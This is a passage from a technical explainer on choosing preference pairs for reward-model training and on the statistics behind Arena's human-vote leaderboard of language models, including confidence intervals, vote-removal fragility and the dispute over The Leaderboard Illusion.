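1. Draw 500 prompts, each with ten responses. This gives 22,500 possible pairs, of which 20,000 become candidates.
2. Use the current reward model to compute the features in its last layer and to predict each preference probability.
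3. Select a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs that makes the determinant large. One version also counts the information from earlier batches.
4. Get labels for the batch, retrain the reward model on all the data and return to step 1.

Finding the best batch in step 3 would take too long, so the method uses an approximation. This amounts to ranking the pairs by p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the information matrix of all the candidates together, and taking the highest-scoring pairs. The ranking favours feature differences that are rare among the candidates, but it scores each pair separately, so two nearly identical pairs can end up in the same batch.

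Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on prompts from HH-RLHF, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the same number of labels, reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal design ranked test responses more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen by the other methods, and their results varied less between runs. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best. All the methods became more efficient when the two responses in a pair could come from different prompts, which lets the data constrain the relative scores of responses to different prompts. Existing reward models supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show whether people find the selected pairs harder to judge.

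### Choosing pairs whose order is uncertain

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D-optimal design, like expected information gain, can use labels on pairs whose order is already clear. They instead calculate a confidence interval for each pair's margin and select the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. This amount is the interval's half-width minus the size of the estimated margin.

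The next table applies four selection rules to three invented pairs, using a half-width of two standard errors. The D-optimal value is for adding one pair to the existing data.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated margin | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Entropy of the answer (bits) | **0.998** | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| D-optimal value | 0.010 | 0.059 | **0.076** |
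| Half-width minus margin | 0.3 | **0.5** | −0.4 |
| Largest plausible margin | 0.5 | 1.5 | **5.6** |

Uncertainty sampling picks pair 1, which has the highest entropy, although its margin is already known fairly precisely. D-optimal design picks pair 3 because its margin is uncertain, although the interval excludes zero. Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair 2. The last rule favors large differences in quality and also picks pair 3.

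In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can require far fewer labels than reducing uncertainty equally everywhere. Suppose each of d pairs depends on a different feature, and all the margins are 1 except one, which is ε. Reducing uncertainty equally takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while Zhao and Jun's rule takes d + 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200. Reward models differ from this ideal case because a label for one response pair also changes the estimates for others.

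Zhao and Jun tested their rule on HH-RLHF, using the dataset's existing labels, a linear reward model and batches of 50 pairs. Their rule was the most accurate on average over 50 runs. The experiment also partly confirms the advantage of D-optimal design, which did well at first but improved little after that. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually became about as accurate as the new rule.

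Uncertainty sampling can fail, as it did in a simulation with 100 pairs. Sixty of the pairs had large margins and varied feature differences. The other 40 had tiny margins because their feature differences were small and shared a common direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these 40, each of which gave only about a fortieth as much information as a typical clear pair, and it learned little about the other features. It settled the order of far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection.

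### Measured savings and failures

The largest recent claim of savings comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), who report in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that their method needed as little as one-sixth of the annotated data to match or outperform methods with fixed selection rules. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models write candidate responses. A group of small neural networks predicts each response's reward, and the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. The system then selects two responses, asks a large language model which is better, and retrains the networks on the accumulated answers.

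Two new selection rules look for pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. One draws two random sets of plausible rewards for the responses, then pairs the response with the highest reward in the first set with the one with the lowest reward in the second. The other picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality. Averaged over four prompt datasets, both rules produced data that trained better reward models and language models than data from random selection, a rule that seeks the greatest uncertainty, or other dueling bandit methods.

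The factor of six is the best reported case, and it compares the system with several fixed rules, not only random selection. Some of those rules also need more annotation per prompt. One has a judge assess all 30 responses to find the best and the worst.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that actively selecting pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate over choosing them at random. The experiments trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the candidate responses. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted margins. The lack of consistent improvement held for several judges, including models from the GPT-5 family. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with the active method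 as with random pairs.

Both papers tested rules that favour large predicted margins, so the rule alone probably doesn't explain the conflict. A more likely reason is the difference in candidate responses. Responses from 30 models of different sizes vary widely in quality, which gives a selection rule more to choose from. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses already make good training pairs, so randomly chosen pairs are informative enough. They tested only one active method and note that larger models could behave differently. The extra computing time also matters less when human experts provide the labels than when another model can provide them in seconds.

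### The dispute over hard pairs

These papers disagree about whether to compare responses of similar quality. Zhao and Jun consider near-ties informative because their order is still unknown. Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward, and Melikidze and colleagues prefer large differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels may be noisy and expensive if the responses are too similar.

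Part of the disagreement arises because "hard" describes different kinds of pairs. The two responses may be nearly identical, so comparing them reveals little about any feature. They may have different strengths that balance out, which makes the answer informative even though it is unpredictable. Or one may be clearly better for a reason that annotators often miss, such as a subtle error in the other response's proof. A predicted probability of 0.5 doesn't distinguish these cases, and it can also mean that annotators have opposite tastes.

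Label errors can reverse the advantage of close pairs. An unpredictable answer isn't necessarily an error, since two equally good responses should each win half the time. Suppose, however, that annotators also record the opposite of their real preference with probability e, for example because they misread a response. The information about the margin becomes

((1 − 2e) p(1 − p))² / (q(1 − q)), where q = e + (1 − 2e)p.

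With no such errors, comparing a close pair with a margin of 0 gives 0.25 units of information, and comparing a clear pair with a margin of 2 gives 0.105. If annotators make errors on 30% of the close pairs and 5% of the clear ones, the figures fall to 0.040 and 0.067, so the clear pair becomes more informative.

However, a wrong label does more damage on a clear pair than on a close one. When a reward model predicts that one response will win with probability p, a label favoring the other response produces a gradient of size p that lowers the margin. That size is 0.98 at a margin of 4 and 0.5 at an even match. Developers worried about careless mistakes should therefore check clear pairs whose labels contradict the model's prediction before removing close pairs.

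Removing pairs is safest when the choice of which pairs to remove doesn't depend on their labels. Suppose annotators prefer A-type responses to B-type responses 75% of the time, and a filter removes half of the answers that favour B because they contradict the current reward model. A-type responses then win 86% of the remaining comparisons, and the fitted margin rises from 1.10 to 1.79, because the filter has removed real minority preferences as if they were noise. Removing close pairs before anyone labels them avoids this bias, but it reduces the information about trade-offs between features. It can also change the fitted scores if no single set of scores matches the preferences, since the fit depends on how often each kind of pair appears.

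Another option is to collect more labels for the hard pairs. If one response is better and each annotator has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong one, the majority of three is wrong 22% of the time. But labeling one pair three times means two fewer pairs in the dataset. Taking the majority also discards information about the margin, a quarter of it for a near-tie, so it is better to train on all three labels. Repeated labels are most useful for finding out why a pair is hard, because they help separate careless mistakes from stable disagreement.

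The experiments in this section don't show which of these policies is best. To find out, researchers would have to train three reward models from the same set of human-labelled pairs, at the same total cost: one on all the pairs, one without the close pairs, and one with extra labels on the close pairs. Shen and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues all used models as annotators, and model errors may not increase on close pairs the way human errors do.

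### Reward-model accuracy and the model it trains

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. Accuracy gives every test pair equal weight, while training pushes the language model towards whatever gets the highest score. Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary responses perfectly but gives its highest scores to a type of bad response that makes up 1% of samples. Only 2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the accuracy is at least 98%. If we generate 8 responses and keep the one with the highest score, we get a bad one 8% of the time. With 500 responses, this happens 99% of the time.

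Zhu and colleagues prove that, in an example with four possible responses, choosing the one with the highest estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however large the number of comparisons n is. This happens because a response with little data can have a high estimated reward by chance. If we choose the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This pessimistic rule still requires data that cover the features of the best responses. Zhu and colleagues see this rule as a justification for the common practice of keeping the trained model close to the starting one, where the reward model is more reliable.

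Some experiments on selecting comparisons also test how good the responses chosen by the reward model are. Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal design led to higher rewards when the reward model picked the best of 500 responses. Zhao and Jun had their reward models choose among eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts and used two larger reward models as judges. Their selection rule scored higher than all five alternatives, but some of the differences were within the margin of error, and its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than over some other methods. They leave open how a reward model's performance affects a language model trained with it.

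The best data can also depend on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues tested a rule that pairs a response from a small Qwen model with one from a much larger Qwen model and always labels the larger model's response as the winner. The rule requires no annotation and worked well for DPO but not for reward models. A possible explanation is that a Bradley-Terry model fit to such data learns to tell the two Qwen models apart, which may be enough to improve a language model but not to rank responses from many other models.

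A judge model's win rates can also fail to show that training has damaged a model. When Oh and colleagues used DeBERTa, a fairly weak reward model, both to label comparisons and to evaluate the results, trained models often beat their starting versions in more than 90% of comparisons. Some of the same models lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. Active selection sometimes reduced these losses. In the harmlessness tests with the small model Gemma-2B, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 12 points with DeBERTa and 10 points with another judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average change was less than half a point for both judges, although win rates were not meaningfully higher than with random selection.

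## Ranking language models from human votes

Arena is a website that ranks language models using votes from people who compare their answers. Researchers launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A company now runs it, and called it LMArena before shortening the name to Arena. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on text prompts, using 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Whether 7 points is a real lead depends on how Arena turns votes into scores.

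### Collecting votes and choosing pairs

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the original procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor writes any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on some 50 models.

According to Arena's *How It Works*, the main mode still works this way in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also lists filters that discard votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily, votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, and votes on surplus copies of very common prompts.

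The rule for choosing pairs has changed several times. Chiang and colleagues used a form of active ranking, in which a pair's chance of selection was proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. A pair with 100 votes was about 31 times as likely to come up as an equally noisy pair with 1,000. Under a later version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, models with high or uncertain scores came up more often. Since at least April 2026, Arena has typically given all public models the same chance of selection, except for new and leading models, which get a higher one.

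### Computing scores and intervals

Arena calculates the ranking in four steps, with LMArena's published code:

1. Weight each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears in the data.
2. Fit a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for the style of the answers.
3. Convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of Bradley-Terry margin is about 174 points.
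4. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for each score.

The weighting in step 1 keeps the ranking from depending on how often each pair of models is compared. Arena's policy states that the scores stay unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities, though this holds only for pairs that have been compared. The weighting also makes the scores somewhat less precise, and Arena reported wider intervals when it improved the weighting in July 2025.

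For step 4, Chiang and colleagues recommend the "sandwich" formula,

variance = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹,

where H is the information the votes would supply if the model were correct, and G measures how much the votes actually vary around its predictions. If the model is correct, H equals G and the formula reduces to the usual H⁻¹. If it is wrong, the interval still describes the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, but not the error in the model's predictions for a particular pair.

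Arena also has to account for ties when it fits the scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, explain that Arena counts each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to both models. Counting ties this way brings the scores closer together. The gap between first and tenth place is 29 points in Arena's table of 18 November 2026, and 36 points in its version without ties from about the same date. But the version without ties has only about three quarters as many votes, and its intervals are wider by about the same proportion as the gap, so leaving out ties does little to separate the models.

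### The votes needed to settle a close race

A 7-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51%, or 0.01 above an even split. With n direct votes between two nearly equal models, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n, so it takes 10,000 votes for that gap to equal two standard errors. With that many votes, a test at the 5% level would detect the lead only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 19,600 votes.

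| Win rate | Lead in points | Direct votes for two standard errors | Votes per model, if each meets only other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 3.5 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 51% | 6.9 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 52% | 13.9 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 55% | 34.9 | 400 | 800 |

These figures leave out ties. If a quarter of the votes are ties, it takes about 13,300 votes to get 10,000 decisive ones.

Arena has far fewer direct votes than this for most pairs. Its 427 models form 90,951 pairs, which average about 100 votes each. Most of the evidence about any two models therefore comes from their results against others. The last column applies the earlier approximation for well-connected comparison graphs, assuming that the opponents are about equally strong and their scores are well known. If two models are never compared directly, it takes a combined 40,000 votes against other models to tell which is stronger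 when one would win 51% of direct votes, but each of those votes also helps to estimate the opponent's score.

Votes comparing each of two models with a third help rank the two only if the margin between them equals the difference between their margins over the third, as it does when each model has a single score. If Carbon did better than Argon against weaker models but lost to Argon head to head, the fitted scores could still put Carbon first.

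The approximation agrees well with Arena's own intervals. In the table of 18 November, two Google models held the top two places. The first had 1526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes, and the second had 1522 ± 5 from 20,779. The approximation gives ±10.4 and ±4.7. If the two errors are independent, the lead is 4 ± 11 points, so the order of the two models was unclear.

Arena shows this uncertainty as a rank spread, which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. The two leading models each had a spread of 1 to 3, and the model in tenth place had a spread of 4 to 21. This method is cautious for any single pair, because two scores with intervals of ±5 overlap until they are 10 points apart, although the uncertainty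 in their difference is only about ±7.

### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues studied how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top of a ranking. Trying every possible subset would take too long, so they use an approximation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. To test the top k places, take the closest pair with one model inside the top k and one outside.
3. Estimate how much the removal of each vote, including votes on other pairs, would change the difference between the two scores.
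4. Remove the most influential votes up to a set limit, refit the scores and check whether the two models have changed places. If they haven't, try the next closest pair.

Because step 4 refits the scores exactly, every change the method finds is real. But it can miss some changes, so a ranking that passes the test may still be fragile.

The researchers applied the method to public datasets from Arena and its offshoots for images, web development and search. They also tested it on data from two sports and from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions.

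| Ranking | Judges | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
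| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on the fitted scores. Still, if a model has 5,000 votes that each supply 0.2 units of information, removing two losses in matchups it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by only about 0.3 points, while its standard error would be about 5.5 points. A swap after removing two votes therefore mainly shows that the models were almost tied, which a confidence interval would also show.

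The share of votes removed can be misleading because, for an equally significant lead, it falls as the dataset grows. In a direct contest with n votes, a lead of two standard errors means the winner has about 2√n more votes than the loser. Removing that many of the winner's votes creates a tie. This takes 200 votes out of 10,000 (2%), but 2,000 out of a million (0.2%).

However, the test can reveal problems that ordinary sampling error doesn't cover. A confidence interval assumes that the votes are a random sample of the preferences we want to measure. With a million votes, a lead can be statistically significant even though 0.2% of the votes could account for all of it. If that many come from careless, dishonest or untypical voters, the lead may not reflect what most people prefer, and collecting more votes in the same way wouldn't help. Huang and colleagues also found cases where a model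 was the sole leader in a ranking based on confidence intervals, but was no longer the sole leader after a small share of the votes was removed. They cite an attack study in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks.

They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and questions designed to separate models. But it also ranks only six models, so the scores of its top models may be further apart. The basketball result shows that this fragility isn't specific to votes on language models.

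### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues criticised Arena's treatment of different developers in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that a few developers could privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best result. Meta, for example, tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena also sampled closed models more often and removed fewer of them than open ones, according to a passage quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

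Privately testing several variants biases the chosen variant's score upward if the published score includes the votes the developer used to choose it. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes. The standard error of each score is about 6.3 points, and the highest of the 27 scores is on average about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high. New votes dilute this error to less than 3 points after another 12,000 votes on the chosen variant.

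In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and noted that it disappears as new votes arrive. It also objected that a graph showing gains of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary variance. Both objections are sound, but 11 points is more than the current leader's advantage and is the gap between fourth and eleventh place in the 18 November table.

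When the variants differ in quality, testing also helps a developer find a better model, at least for Arena's voters. LMArena considers this a benefit. Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers will fit their models to Arena instead of improving them generally. Their main evidence is an experiment in which training on Arena data improved results on ArenaHard by up to 112% in relative terms. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the figure doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard. The experiment still shows that Arena data can help a model on Arena-like prompts, so developers who receive more of it have an advantage.

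They also disagreed about identical models that received different scores. LMArena pointed out that in one example, the intervals around the two scores overlap: 1069 ± 27 and 1054 ± about 20. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 17, so chance could easily produce it.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, it began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until the models had received enough votes after release. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, and developers can't stop testing of a public model once it has begun. The move to nearly uniform sampling also addresses part of the criticism. But developers can still test several variants, withdraw unreleased ones and receive conversation data from these tests. Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to companies whose models it ranks.

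### Changing voters and prompts

More votes narrow the intervals, but the result is still an average over whoever votes and whatever they ask, and both change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share also rose when they followed individual voters, so new visitors alone can't explain the increase.

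The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, which suggests that comparisons are more stable over time than absolute judgements. The fitted margins can still shrink if people vote "both are bad" more often and the fit counts those votes as ties. The share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% on average for 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both years. For a model that wins 60% of decisive votes, that rise would reduce its lead from 59 points to 54, even if neither model changed.

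Arena itself sometimes changes the mix of prompts. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles between two models, and since May these votes have counted. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias, which can correct these two biases but not the difference between the new prompts and the old ones.

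### Style

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. Arena tries to separate this from the rest of a model's quality with

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j) + b·x))),

where x lists the differences in style between the two answers and b contains the fitted effect of each difference. The scores then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

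The correction assumes that style has the same effect on every prompt and that we don't want to count it as quality. Both assumptions can fail. A longer answer may be better because it contains a necessary explanation, and correcting for length then removes part of a real advantage. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects in its ranking of search systems and returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for that ranking. The correction can also affect the top of the text ranking. Meta's best model was third in the table of 18 November, which includes the correction, but seventh in an earlier Arena table without it. Some of that difference could come from votes cast in between.

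Developers can also train a model to suit the voters. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard and tightened its policy. More votes on the customised version would have measured its appeal more precisely, but users still would not have known how good the released model was.

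### Rankings that depend on the task

Suppose one model beats another 55% of the time on coding prompts and 45% of the time on writing prompts. If 40% of the prompts are about coding, it wins 49% of all votes and ranks second. If 60% are about coding, it wins 51% and ranks first. Unlimited votes would establish the order for each mix, but not which mix the ranking should use.

Arena therefore publishes separate rankings by category. On 22 November 2026, Carbon led by 7 points in the overall ranking but by 1 point on software prompts, which account for a third of the votes. A 1-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.1%, and it would take about 480,000 direct votes between the two models for that lead to equal two standard errors. For most people choosing a model to write software, price or speed would matter more than this difference.

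Narrower categories can be closer to what a user needs, but they have fewer votes. On hard English prompts, Arena's leader had 1544 ± 19 points from 1,022 votes and a rank spread of 1 to 13. In conversations with several turns, the leader had 1564 ± 25 points from 605 votes. More votes would narrow these intervals. Harder prompts may also help distinguish models, because Arena reports that models are further apart on the 5.5% of prompts it classifies as expert level.
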